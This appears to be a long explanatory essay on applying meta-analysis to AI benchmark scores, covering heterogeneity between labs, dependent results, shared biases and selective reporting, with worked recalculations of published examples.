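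Metrologists call the excess spread dark uncertainty. Each laboratory estimates its own error as well as it can, and the part it missed shows up only when someone compares results across laboratories. This is common even in very careful work. Physicists have measured the gravitational constant hundreds of times, and the values differ by much more than their stated errors allow. Koepke and colleagues report that researchers moved a torsion balance used for these measurements from France to Maryland to look for the cause.

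The seven-point gap between DeepSeek's and CAISI's scores for V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified looks like dark uncertainty. DL estimates τ at 4.4 points and the pooled score at 77.4%, with an interval from 70.6% to 84.3%. This reflects the uncertainty better than the common-effect average of 78.6% with its standard error of 1.5 points, though with two results even the DL interval is probably much too narrow. As in physics, it would be better to find the cause, and evaluators can look for it by swapping scaffolds, which is easier than moving physical apparatus such as a torsion balance.

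Even when labs run the same benchmark, they may not be measuring the same thing. Artificial Analysis and Surge AI both run GDP.pdf, a benchmark about long professional documents, on the same 100 tasks. Surge AI sends the model the original file, while Artificial Analysis sends extracted text and page images, and they use different AI models as judges. Artificial Analysis warns that the scores are not directly comparable. Pooling them makes sense for someone who wants to know how a model does across reasonable procedures, but not for someone who wants its score under one particular procedure.

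The labs' errors also have to centre on the true value, because τ doesn't measure a bias they all share. Koepke and colleagues mention blood tests for vitamin D that may read persistently high or low depending on the antibody. Every benchmark score could likewise be too high if developers all tune their scaffolds to the benchmark.

Finally, the labs have to be interchangeable. In *Statistics in Metrology*, Sedransk, Rukhin and Toman assume that all participants are equally qualified. AI developers are qualified, but they grade their own products, and six of the seven developer scores that Epoch AI compared with its own were slightly higher. An evaluator with enough results should include in the regression whether each score came from a developer or an independent lab.

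### Several benchmarks of one skill

Whether several programming benchmarks, for example, are exchangeable depends on how strictly the evaluator defines programming. The Index counts two quite different evaluations as coding. FrontierCode 2.0 consists of changes to open-source software and measures whether a maintainer would accept them. Terminal-Bench 4.0 also covers system administration, security and training models. Someone who knew the two AI models well might easily expect one of them to do better on the kind of work in Terminal-Bench.

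An inclusion rule written before the results come in would help, for instance "public benchmarks in which a model edits an existing codebase and hidden tests check the result". Readers would then know which new benchmarks the mean applies to, and the evaluator could not drop a benchmark because of its result. Medical reviews similarly state in advance which trials are eligible.

Narrowing the definition can make the benchmarks agree better, but it may leave too few to estimate the lead precisely. If we pool only the three programming benchmarks in the example, τ falls to 2.6 points and A's mean lead is 9.9. But with three results the HKSJ interval runs from 0.1 to 19.8, which is wider than the interval from all five. Most evaluators will have this problem, because a skill narrow enough to make the benchmarks exchangeable will rarely have ten good benchmarks.

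### A deliberately mixed panel

Higgins and colleagues note that meta-analysis is not an option if effects are different and unrelated. A panel that combines office work, programming, physics and general knowledge comes close to that case. Its makers deliberately chose different benchmarks, and it is hard to name another benchmark that would be "similar" to all of them.

It is still possible to average the results, provided that the average is only about the panel. The evaluator states a weight aᵢ for each benchmark, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculates

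mean = Σaᵢyᵢ, standard error = √Σaᵢ²sᵢ²

if the errors are independent. With equal weights, this is the simple average of 7.0 points from the worked example, and its interval runs from 4.9 to 9.1.

That interval is correct for the average lead on these five benchmarks, though it looks far too narrow for leads that range from −2 to 16. If the whole evaluation were repeated many times with the same five benchmarks, using new items of the same kind and new runs each time, A's true lead on each benchmark would stay the same, low on benchmark 3 and high on benchmark 5. The differences between benchmarks therefore wouldn't make the average vary. About 95% of the intervals would contain the average of the five true leads, even if those leads were a hundred points apart. This doesn't require assuming that the benchmarks represent a population or are exchangeable.

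| Question | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A's average lead on these five benchmarks | 7.0 | 4.9 to 9.1 |
| A's average lead on all similar benchmarks (HKSJ) | 6.3 | −1.5 to 14.1 |
| A's true lead on one new, similar benchmark | 6.3 | −7.8 to 20.4 |

(The last row uses the multiplier with k − 1 degrees of freedom.) The narrow interval is misleading if readers take it as an answer to one of the other questions. If true leads vary with a τ of 4.6 points, intervals calculated the same way as 7.0 ± 2.1 from new sets of five benchmarks would contain the average over all similar benchmarks only about 64% of the time, and the true lead on a single new benchmark about 32% of the time.

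The weights are a choice, and different weights give a different, equally correct answer. If benchmark 3 resembled a buyer's work and received 40% of the weight, with 15% for each of the others, A's lead would be 4.8 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 6.9. DL would never produce such weights, because it weights results only by their precision. Choosing the weights partly meets Manski's demand, because a buyer can make them reflect a real mix of tasks, but the benchmarks may still not resemble those tasks.

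### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a fixed panel of this kind. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, averages nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Evaluation | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% |
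| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% |

These weights do not appear to depend on precision. HLE-Diamond has 25 times as many questions as CritPt but gets the same weight. The weights reflect a judgment about what matters, and they affect the result. Raschka (2026) lists the category scores behind Mistral Large 4's total of 26.0 under version 5.0 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. With 40% of the weight on knowledge work and 20% on each of the others, the total would be about 29.

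Artificial Analysis is less explicit about the uncertainty in its Index. In August 2026 it mentioned 95% confidence intervals on its home page for several other measures, including AA-Briefcase and its comparison of companies that host the same model, but not in its descriptions of the Index.

The task counts allow a rough estimate of the largest possible sampling error for every evaluation except AA-Briefcase, which uses a rating from head-to-head comparisons. Sampling error in the other eight is largest if a model scores 50% on each and gets the same result every time it repeats a task. In that case, they would add about 1.5 points to the standard error of the Index, or 3 points either way at 95% confidence. Almost all of that comes from the four coding and science evaluations, which together make up half the Index's weight but have only 308 tasks.

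The error would be smaller for a claim about exactly these tasks, and Artificial Analysis reduces it further by running the coding and science evaluations three to five times.

Some of the Index's uncertainty comes from the choice of datasets and graders rather than from sampling. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated one dataset and replaced the AI models that grade three evaluations. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points even though the model hadn't changed.

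The panel also changes often. Artificial Analysis has published nine versions since January 2026, and none of the nine current evaluations was in the January version in its present form. The weights have changed too, from 25% for each category to 34% for agentic tasks in June and back to equal shares in October. Raschka therefore stores each model's score with its version number, and warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

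## Do seeds, labs and related benchmarks count as independent results?

DL's formulas assume that the k results are independent, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as one result before calculating anything. For example, Artificial Analysis runs the coding and science evaluations in its Index three to five times. Entering each run into DL as a separate result would give a much narrower interval than averaging the runs first, although the data would be the same.

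### Repeat runs

A new evaluation seed gives another run of the same model on the same items. In Miller's example, the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. If there are 200 items, one run has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the evaluator enters ten runs as ten independent results, the common-effect standard error is 3.5/√10, or 1.1 points. The true standard error is twice that, 2.2 points, because all ten runs share the same error from the choice of items.

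DL doesn't correct this mistake. Ten independent results that share one true value would give an average Q of 9, but these ten average about 6, because runs on the same items agree more closely than their standard errors predict. DL then estimates τ² as zero about 86% of the time. The evaluator should average the ten runs into one result and give it a standard error of 2.2 points.

A training seed is different, because changing it and training again produces a different model. This matters to a researcher comparing training methods. If the researcher trains three models with each method and tests every model ten times, there are three independent results per method, not 30. A buyer choosing between two released models doesn't need results from other training seeds, because the buyer will use only those two models.

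### Twenty results from five benchmarks

Suppose four labs each run the five benchmarks from the worked example, producing 20 results. If the true leads vary between benchmarks with a standard deviation of τ, that variation adds τ/√5 to the standard error of the mean, because there are still only five benchmarks. An evaluator who enters the 20 results as independent divides by √20 instead, which halves that part of the standard error. With a τ of 4.6 points, it falls from about 2 points to about 1.

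In the extreme case, all four labs measure the same leads of 4, 10, −2, 7 and 16 points. The simple average is 7.0. An ordinary 95% t interval runs from −1.3 to 15.3 if the five results are counted once, but from 4.1 to 9.9 if all 20 are treated as independent. The second interval excludes zero only because each result is counted four times. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true mean over similar benchmarks only about 61% of the time.

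In practice, labs don't get exactly the same results, so averaging over several of them reduces the errors from any one lab's set-up. This improves our estimates for these five benchmarks but gives us no information about a sixth.

In the slides *Meta-regression with Dependent Effect Size Estimates*, Hedges (2010) distinguishes dependence between sampling errors from dependence between true values. Sampling errors are correlated when studies share patients or a control group. In AI benchmarking, they are correlated when labs use the same test items, or when an evaluator pools model A's lead over model B with its lead over model C, since both leads depend on A's score. True values are correlated when, for example, several studies come from one laboratory.

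Related benchmarks can have both problems. MMLU-Pro is a harder extension of the knowledge test MMLU, and MMMLU is a translation of MMLU into other languages. An evaluator who pools all three counts some questions more than once, and a model that is unusually good at this style of question will probably do well on all of them.

### Multilevel models

Multilevel meta-analysis lets results from the same source share part of their deviation from the mean. Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, used it for programs that classify the sentiment of Twitter messages, for instance as positive or negative. They collected 195 accuracies from 20 studies, which contributed between 2 and 39 each. Their model for accuracy i in study j is

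yᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall mean, uⱼ is the deviation that all of study j's results share, vᵢⱼ is the deviation of one particular result, and eᵢⱼ is sampling error. (They first transformed the accuracies, because some were close to 100%.) DL has only one term for heterogeneity, so it can't separate uⱼ from vᵢⱼ.

About 71% of the variation was between studies and 29% was within them, with almost none from sampling error. The mean accuracy was 80%, with an interval from 75% to 85%. Treating all 195 accuracies as independent would have narrowed the interval to roughly 78% to 82%. If every study had contributed equally, the 195 accuracies would count as about 27 independent ones. The study with 39 accuracies counts as about 1.4 independent results, only slightly more than the roughly 1.2 for a study with two.

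Rohde and colleagues also tried to explain the variation between studies. In their largest model, neural networks beat classical methods by the equivalent of about 8 points at an accuracy of 80%. But all twelve study features together explained only a third of the variation. The rest could come from anything else the studies did differently.

For the 20 AI results, the benchmarks could take the place of the studies. The difficulty is that each result also belongs to a lab, and a lab whose scaffold suits Model A may find a larger lead for A on every benchmark. If all four labs run all five benchmarks, the variance of the average is

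V(benchmark)/5 + V(lab)/4 + V(rest)/20

plus the part from sampling error. No single value of k is right for all three terms. A model that groups results only by benchmark leaves out the second term.

### Robust standard errors

Multilevel models require the evaluator to describe how the results depend on each other. Hedges, Tipton and Johnson (2010), in *Robust variance estimation in meta-regression with dependent effect size estimates*, proposed a method that doesn't need the correlations. The analyst sorts the results into groups and assumes only that different groups are independent. For a pooled mean, the estimated variance is

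Σⱼ(Σᵢwᵢⱼrᵢⱼ)² / (ΣⱼΣᵢwᵢⱼ)²

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of result i in group j, and rᵢⱼ is its distance from the pooled mean.

The important step is adding up the distances within each group before squaring them. In the example with four identical labs, the five benchmarks lie −3, 3, −9, 0 and 9 points from the mean. With equal weights of 1, the group sums are four times as large (−12, 12, −36, 0 and 36), and their squares total 2,880. Dividing by 20² gives 7.2. A correction of 5/4 for the small number of groups raises this to 9, so the standard error is 3.0 points. The five original results give the same standard error, so the extra copies no longer make the average look more certain.

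The method needs enough groups, however many results each contains. The 2010 paper suggests that 20 to 40 studies may be enough. Fisher and Tipton (2015), in *robumeta*, review simulations in which intervals for a mean were adequate with as few as 10 studies, but intervals for the effect of a study characteristic needed more than 40. Corrections from Tipton (2015), in *Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression*, make much smaller sets usable. They give each estimate its own degrees of freedom, and Fisher and Tipton report that the approximation is valid when this number is above 4. Five equally weighted benchmarks give exactly 4. The result in that case is the ordinary t interval, but unequal weights would lower the number further.

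*Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2021) combines the two approaches. The analyst chooses a multilevel model that also allows for correlated sampling errors, guesses the correlation, and calculates robust standard errors in case the model is wrong. A bad guess makes the pooled mean less precise, but the standard errors remain valid if there are enough groups. This suits AI evaluation, where several labs often use the same items but nobody knows how strongly their errors are correlated.

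The evaluator still has to choose the groups. Putting MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU in one group is safer than treating them as three separate groups, but it leaves fewer groups. Grouping by benchmark also doesn't account for a lab effect that all the benchmarks share, because that effect makes the groups dependent on each other.

### Similar items

The same problem exists inside a benchmark when several items are near-copies. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by the similarity of their wording, using software that converts each text into a list of numbers. They assume that all prompts in a group have the same chance of success, and they average over groups instead of prompts. They estimate that current practice overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

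They tested two small language models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, on four sets of adversarial prompts. On one set, the plain success rates were 31% and 21%. Grouping the prompts changed the rates to 26% and 24%, removing most of the difference. Grouping them by human labels instead reversed the order, to 20% and 23%. The plain averages had given more weight to the kinds of attack with the most near-copies.

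The intervals on this set became narrower, which is surprising if there are fewer independent prompts than people thought. They narrowed because the model treats the groups in this benchmark as a fixed panel, so a claim about new kinds of attack would need a wider interval.

### Why labs get different scores

The number of independent results that several labs provide depends on why their scores differ. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public repository of more than 200,000 evaluation results in a common format. It mentions a well-known case where Meta's LLaMA 65B model scored 63.7 on MMLU in one report and 48.8 in another. The gap came from the evaluation software, which formats the questions and marks the answers.

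Popular evaluation libraries also differ in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. For GPQA Diamond, one library sets it to 0, another to 0.5 and a third to 1.0, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

Open models add another source of variation because many companies sell access to the same model. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 providers, and scores ranged from about 80% to below 40%. That gap is much larger than most differences between competing models. Some providers cut answers short, returned empty ones, or passed on the wrong settings.

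Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, and compared each answer's score with the official one. On one benchmark, the official run of the model Pythia had produced only empty answers and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another, the same recipe selected different test examples because a data-processing tool had changed the order of the rows. On a third benchmark, the two scores matched for about 92% of answers, which is what random variation would produce.

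Some of these causes affect a single lab, while others affect every lab that made the same choice. If ten labs run a benchmark but six use one software package and four use another, the ten results contain only two draws of the software effect. The evaluator should group the results by software, but this is often impossible because 98% of the records in the repository omit the platform that ran the model or mark it as unknown.

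### A shift that every result shares

Grouping also can't help if all the results share the same error. Suppose every benchmark overstates A's lead by the same amount, c. Ignoring sampling error, the results are

yᵢ = μ + c + δᵢ

where μ is the mean lead we want to know and δᵢ is the deviation of benchmark i. Let V be the total variance apart from sampling error, with a share r coming from c and the rest from the δᵢ. (The shift c has only one value in this set of results, so its variance describes how much it would differ across many such comparisons.)

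Subtracting the average of the results gives

yᵢ − ȳ = δᵢ − δ̄

The shift has cancelled. Q uses only distances from the mean, so it can't detect c, however large c is. DL therefore estimates τ² at (1 − r)V on average, and reports a variance for the mean of (1 − r)V/k. The true variance is rV + (1 − r)V/k, because averaging k results doesn't reduce an error that all of them share. The true variance is larger than the reported one by a factor of

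1 + kr/(1 − r)

With five results and r = 0.5, the factor is 6, so the true standard error is about 2.4 times the reported one. The table gives the factor for other cases and, in brackets, the share of nominal 95% intervals that would contain μ.

| Share r | 5 results | 20 results | 80 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 (88%) | 3.2 (73%) | 9.9 (47%) |
| 0.25 | 2.7 (77%) | 7.7 (52%) | 27.7 (29%) |
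| 0.5 | 6.0 (58%) | 21.0 (33%) | 81.0 (17%) |

Adding benchmarks makes the average slightly more accurate, but it worsens the problem because the reported interval shrinks much faster than the real error. HKSJ and robust standard errors have the same weakness, since both rely on distances from the pooled mean.

In the worked example, the DL estimate of τ² is 20.8. If r were 0.5, the shared shift would also have a variance of 20.8, and the interval for A's mean lead would run from −3.7 to 16.3 instead of 1.9 to 10.8. This is the same as the prediction interval with the 1.96 multiplier, because a shared shift of this size adds as much variance as predicting the result of one new benchmark.

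An evaluator can't estimate r from the results, but can work out how large a shared bias would change the conclusion. The DL interval starts at 1.9 points, so the lead would stop being significant if the benchmarks shared a bias of 1.9 points in A's favour. Readers can then judge whether a bias of that size is plausible.

### Where shared shifts come from

A bias that affects both models equally cancels when we subtract their scores. A bias matters for a lead only when it favours one model on most benchmarks.

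The best-known source is contamination, when a model's training data include the test items. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how models can then get unrealistic scores by memorising answers. IBM Research compares benchmarks to unproctored exams that use the same questions year after year. Suppose contamination raises A's lead on the five benchmarks by 2, 4, 6, 3 and 5 points. The average of these numbers, 4 points, is added to the pooled lead, and only the differences between them can add to Q. Testing both models on newly written items of the same kind would reveal more about this bias than adding ten more public benchmarks.

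Using one scaffold throughout can have a similar effect. Batzner and colleagues found that switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. An evaluator who used one of these scaffolds on every benchmark could find that one model consistently led, partly because of the scaffold. The same would happen if the evaluator reached Model B through a poor provider every time.

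Developers can also tune a model to the style of benchmarks in general. Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, defines "benchmaxxing" as training for benchmark success in ways that diverge from what users care about. Whether this counts as bias depends on the estimand. If A does better on tests of this kind, its lead on similar benchmarks is real. That lead is biased only as an estimate of how much better A will be at a user's work, which is usually what the user wants to know.

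Developers have strong incentives to tune their models to benchmarks. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies of problems with benchmarks in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and found that commercial competition shapes how people use them, often in favour of record scores. If two developers tune equally hard, much of the effect cancels when their models are compared, but nobody outside the companies can check whether they do.

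### Selective reporting

Developers choose which results to publish. Eleven leading developers released 139 models in 2025, and their announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each highlighted by only one developer. AIME 2025, the most often highlighted, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

Somebody who pools results from announcements is pooling benchmarks that the developers selected. This doesn't prove that developers hid bad results. A company that sells a coding model has good reason to highlight coding tests, and some results may appear only in technical documents. *GardenBench* (2026) also notes that outside researchers have measured lower scores than developers reported on certain benchmarks.

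Selective publication can make one model appear to lead when it doesn't. Suppose A and B are equally good on average, and the measured leads vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. A's developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes the five on which A does best. The published leads will average about 3.7 points, with a standard deviation of only about 3. A typical DL interval would run from about 1 to 6.5 points, which excludes the true value of zero. Leaving out A's worst results also makes the remaining ones agree better, so DL widens the interval less.

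Collecting results in a repository doesn't solve this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting tool that uses the same repository as Batzner and colleagues, warns that missing results probably differ systematically from the included ones and that it doesn't model the difference.

### Why small results can do the most damage

Small benchmarks produce the most exaggerated findings when people report only significant ones. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, studied this for older language benchmarks. On WNLI, which had 147 test items, a new model would have had to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 points to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Researchers claimed an average improvement of 1.7 points. On a test this small, an improvement usually reaches significance only if luck has made it look much larger than it is.

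Random-effects weights make the bias from selective reporting worse. Suppose model A's true lead is 3 points on every benchmark, and its developer reports only leads that are significantly above zero. One large benchmark has a standard error of 1 point, and four small ones have standard errors of 4 points. A lead on a small benchmark must then be at least 7.8 points to be reported. On average, the reported leads are 3.3 points on the large benchmark and 9.8 on each small one.

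| Method | Weight of the large benchmark | Mean lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-effect | 80% | 4.6 | 2.8 to 6.3 |
| DL | 37% | 7.4 | 3.4 to 11.4 |

The true lead is 3 points on every benchmark, but DL treats the gap between the large benchmark and the small ones as heterogeneity, with a τ of 3.2 points. It therefore gives more weight to the small benchmarks, and its interval misses the true lead despite being more than twice as wide. If the small benchmarks had shown larger leads because A really was better at those tasks, DL's weights would have been reasonable. The five results alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

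### Corrections from medicine

Medical researchers and psychologists have several methods for correcting this kind of bias, and *Tutorial* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates three. Selection models estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, and give more weight to the kinds of result that are probably missing. PET-PEESE uses regression to predict what a study with no sampling error would find. PET regresses the results on their standard errors, while PEESE uses the squared standard errors. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis averages over many such models, giving more weight to those that predict the data well.

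In the example, the PET estimate of A's lead is 1.1 points and the PEESE estimate is 2.8, while the true value is 3. The usual PET-PEESE rule is to use the PEESE estimate only if the PET estimate is significantly above zero. It isn't here, so an analyst would report 1.1. That is closer to the truth than DL's 7.4, but it is too low and, with only five results, very uncertain.

A more basic problem is that these corrections rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI benchmarks. They treat a link between small samples and large effects as a sign of bias, but small benchmarks often contain long, difficult tasks on which models may really differ more. Selection models usually assume that the chance of publication depends on statistical significance. AI developers may care more about beating a rival's score, whether or not the difference is significant.

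Anyone with access to a released model can run a public benchmark that its developer left out, whereas outsiders can't easily repeat a drug trial that a company didn't publish. An AI evaluator who lists the benchmarks in advance and runs all of them therefore doesn't need to estimate what is missing.

### Variants that nobody else can test

This doesn't work for models that a developer tested privately and never released. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites evidence that Meta tried 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where people compare models' answers, and released the best. If 27 equally good variants had independent errors, the winner's score would be about two standard errors too high on average. If the developer chose the winner by its average over a set of benchmarks, that excess would be spread across the set and act partly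 as a shared shift.

Similar variants make similar mistakes, which reduces the bias. Yang and Chen pooled all the items and found a correlation of 0.90 between variants of the same Qwen2.5 model, which would reduce the winner's advantage to about 0.6 standard errors. But leaderboards often rank models by their average score across several benchmarks, and the correlation between these averages was only 0.46, which would make the advantage about 1.5 standard errors.

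The two correlations differ because the benchmarks differ in size. The family's average combined results from MMLU, which has 14,042 items, and GSM8K, a mathematics test with 1,319. MMLU dominates when every item counts equally. When the two benchmarks count equally, GSM8K accounts for 91% of the sampling variance, and the variants' errors were much less alike on GSM8K than on MMLU.

Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tried or how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate, for each possible correlation between variants, how many a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being significant. The method adapts the "file-drawer number" from meta-analysis, which is the number of unpublished null results that would overturn a finding. They applied it to 394 claims that one model beats the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models. In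 391 cases the lead was too small to be significant even if the developer had tried only one variant. Of the other three leads, one would stop being significant if the developer had tried as few as three variants.

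## What happened when researchers pooled AI evaluations this way?

Language researchers sought ways to combine results across datasets well before chatbots. In *Estimating effect size across datasets*, Søgaard (2013) adapted existing tests for comparing learning algorithms, replacing the bell curve they assumed with the lopsided Gumbel distribution. In *Meta-Analysis for Retrieval Experiments Involving Multiple Test Collections*, Soboroff (2018) applied random-effects meta-analysis to search systems, which researchers usually test on several collections of documents.

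*Ranger* (Sertkan, Althammer and Hofstätter, 2023) made Soboroff's approach available as free software. The toolkit takes two systems' scores on every item, calculates the average difference on each task, and pools these differences with DL.

The researchers first compared BERT, a language model from 2018, with DistilBERT, a smaller model based on it, on seven tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The pooled result slightly but significantly favours BERT. DistilBERT did much worse on one small task and much better on another, but these tasks got only 0.7% and 1.7% of the weight. Equal weighting would have given each about 14%. DL produces such uneven weights only when its estimate of τ² is small compared with the sampling variance of the small tasks. The average therefore mostly reflects the tasks with large test sets.

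Sertkan and colleagues' second example compares two search systems using nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a system ranks its first ten results. They argue that averaging this score over different tasks is meaningless because the scores aren't comparable. But they pool the raw differences in nDCG@10 and report an average gain of 0.05. With equal weights, the average difference equals the difference between the two averages, so their objection applies to their own result too. The toolkit offers standardised differences, which would have been easier to defend here. It also calculates intervals with the 1.96 multiplier, which is too small for a handful of tasks.

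### Counting datasets instead of averaging

In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) ask on how many of the tested datasets one system is really better than another, and on which ones, rather than averaging the results.

Simply counting the datasets with a significant difference often overstates how many datasets the systems really differ on. In a simulation with 100 independent datasets and two equally good systems, this count was at least one 96% of the time.

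To claim that a system is better on at least u datasets, Dror and colleagues set aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and test whether the rest show an effect on at least one dataset. They use a Bonferroni version of this test, which multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number of p-values that remain and is valid even if the datasets overlap. They also use a Fisher version, which combines all the remaining p-values and is usually more sensitive, but requires independent datasets.

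One of their examples compares two programs that analyse sentence structure, Mate and Redshift, on seven kinds of text. Mate scored higher on all seven, but only two of the p-values were below 0.05:

0.0046, 0.0376, 0.0823, 0.0912, 0.0969, 0.0979, 0.1662

Setting aside the four smallest p-values leaves three that are unimpressive individually, but Fisher's method combines them into a p-value of 0.045. Setting aside a fifth raises the combined value to 0.083. The data therefore support the claim that Mate is better on at least five of the seven. The Bonferroni version of the test supports only the claim that Mate is better on at least one.

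When datasets overlap, a simple count of significant results can be far too high. In a comparison of two methods for classifying product reviews, 10 of 12 test set-ups showed a significant difference, but each set-up shared its test reviews with two others. The Bonferroni version of the count supports only six.

The direction of each difference also needs checking. Dror and colleagues list six languages in which a model called MIMICK beats a rival at labelling parts of speech, but in their own table of scores MIMICK does worse in three of them (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The p-values were apparently two-sided, so a significant loss counted the same as a significant win.

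Counting suits a deliberately mixed panel because it involves no claim about a wider population of datasets. But it doesn't measure how large the differences are, and a small difference is more likely to be counted if the dataset is large.

### Twelve economics problems

*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses DL and gives enough detail to check. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 60 types of science problem, 12 from each of five fields. For each type, the model answered 50 versions with different numbers, once without examples and once after seeing ten examples with answers but no working. The examples followed the same formula as the question, so one would expect them to help.

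In economics, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.7%. Jang and colleagues first tested such changes using each answer as a unit, with 600 answers per field in each condition. They then treated each problem type as a study and pooled the 12 changes in each field with DL.

| Field | Simple change in points | DL mean | DL 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | −15.7 | −12.8 | −19.0 to −6.6 | 91% |
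| Geoscience | +13.3 | +13.1 | 1.0 to 25.2 | 95% |
| Chemistry | −6.2 | −5.3 | includes zero (p = 0.24) | 95% |

The researchers found no effect in physics or biology. The choice of unit matters most in chemistry, where the p-value was 0.007 when each answer counted as a unit. Six hundred answers can show that accuracy fell on these 12 problem types, but 12 very different changes in accuracy are much weaker evidence about chemistry problems in general.

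Their intervals use the 1.96 multiplier, so it is worth recalculating the economics result with HKSJ. The accuracies for each problem type are:

| Problem | Without examples | With examples | Change | Standard error | DL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income a consumer needs | 76% | 14% | −62 | 7.9 | 6% |
| Deadweight loss, competitive market | 98% | 64% | −34 | 7.2 | 7% |
| Cartel price | 90% | 58% | −32 | 8.2 | 6% |
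| Consumer surplus, two firms | 100% | 74% | −26 | 6.4 | 7% |
| Deadweight loss, monopoly | 100% | 80% | −20 | 5.9 | 8% |
| Marginal product of labour | 100% | 96% | −4 | 3.4 | 9% |
| Deadweight loss from a tax | 100% | 96% | −4 | 3.4 | 9% |
| Price, competitive market | 96% | 92% | −4 | 5.0 | 8% |
| Consumer surplus, monopoly | 100% | 98% | −2 | 2.8 | 10% |
| Output after hiring | 100% | 100% | 0 | 2.0 | 10% |
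| Demand after a price rise | 100% | 100% | 0 | 2.0 | 10% |
| Price ratio in an exchange economy | 0% | 0% | 0 | 2.0 | 10% |

Because some scores are 0% or 100%, the standard errors in the table were calculated after adding 0.5 to the numbers of right and wrong answers. The calculation assumes that the two sets of answers are independent.

Q is 115.0, whereas sampling error alone would give about 11. With c = 1.031, τ² is (115.0 − 11)/1.031, or 100.9, so τ is 10.0 points. The DerSimonian-Laird mean is −12.9 with a standard error of 3.22, and the 95% interval runs from −19.2 to −6.6, almost exactly as published.

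HKSJ multiplies the standard error by the square root of q. Here q is 2.67, so the standard error rises by a factor of 1.63, to 5.25. With 12 results, the multiplier for the interval is 2.20, so the interval runs from −24.4 to −1.3. It still excludes zero, but the p-value rises from below 0.0001 to about 0.03.

The prediction interval for the true change in accuracy on a new, similar economics problem runs from −36 to 10 points (with k − 1 degrees of freedom). The examples might therefore improve accuracy on some economics problems, although they did not raise it on any of these 12.

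A q of 2.67 also suggests that DL has underestimated τ². The three problems with no change have 63% of the common-effect weight, and DL uses those weights to measure the disagreement. The Paule-Mandel method gives a τ of 18.4 points instead of 10.0. The mean is then −14.6, with an HKSJ interval from −26.8 to −2.5 and a prediction interval from −57 to 28. The choice of estimator hardly affects the conclusion about the average, but it nearly doubles the predicted range for a new problem.

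The 12 results also may not be independent, because ten of the problems form five pairs that each share an economic model, such as two about a monopoly. Averaging within each pair leaves seven results, and an ordinary t interval for their mean runs from about −26 to −2, so there is again evidence of an average fall.

The same calculation gives the geoscience result an HKSJ interval from −4.2 to 30.5 points and a prediction interval from −35 to 61, so the average gain is no longer distinguishable from zero. Accuracy rose on six problems, fell on four and stayed the same on two. Much of the average gain comes from a problem about how long sediment takes to settle, where accuracy rose from 26% to 100%. Jang and colleagues reproduce an answer to it in which the model used the right law but subtracted a change in depth that it should have added. The examples revealed the correct convention. When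 they dropped the two problems with the largest gains, the average gain fell from 13.3 points to 4.6.

Examples seem to help when they resolve something the question leaves unclear, and someone writing a new geoscience problem can check whether this applies.

The chemistry average of about −5 points is even less informative about how examples affect a typical problem, because individual changes ranged from −56 to +66 points.

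For economics, both Bonferroni's and Fisher's versions of the counting method, using one-sided exact tests, support a real fall in accuracy on at least five of the 12 problems, the first five in the table. I think "accuracy clearly fell on five problems, by 20 to 62 points, and changed little on the other seven" summarizes this panel better than the single figure −12.8.

### Eight collections of speech

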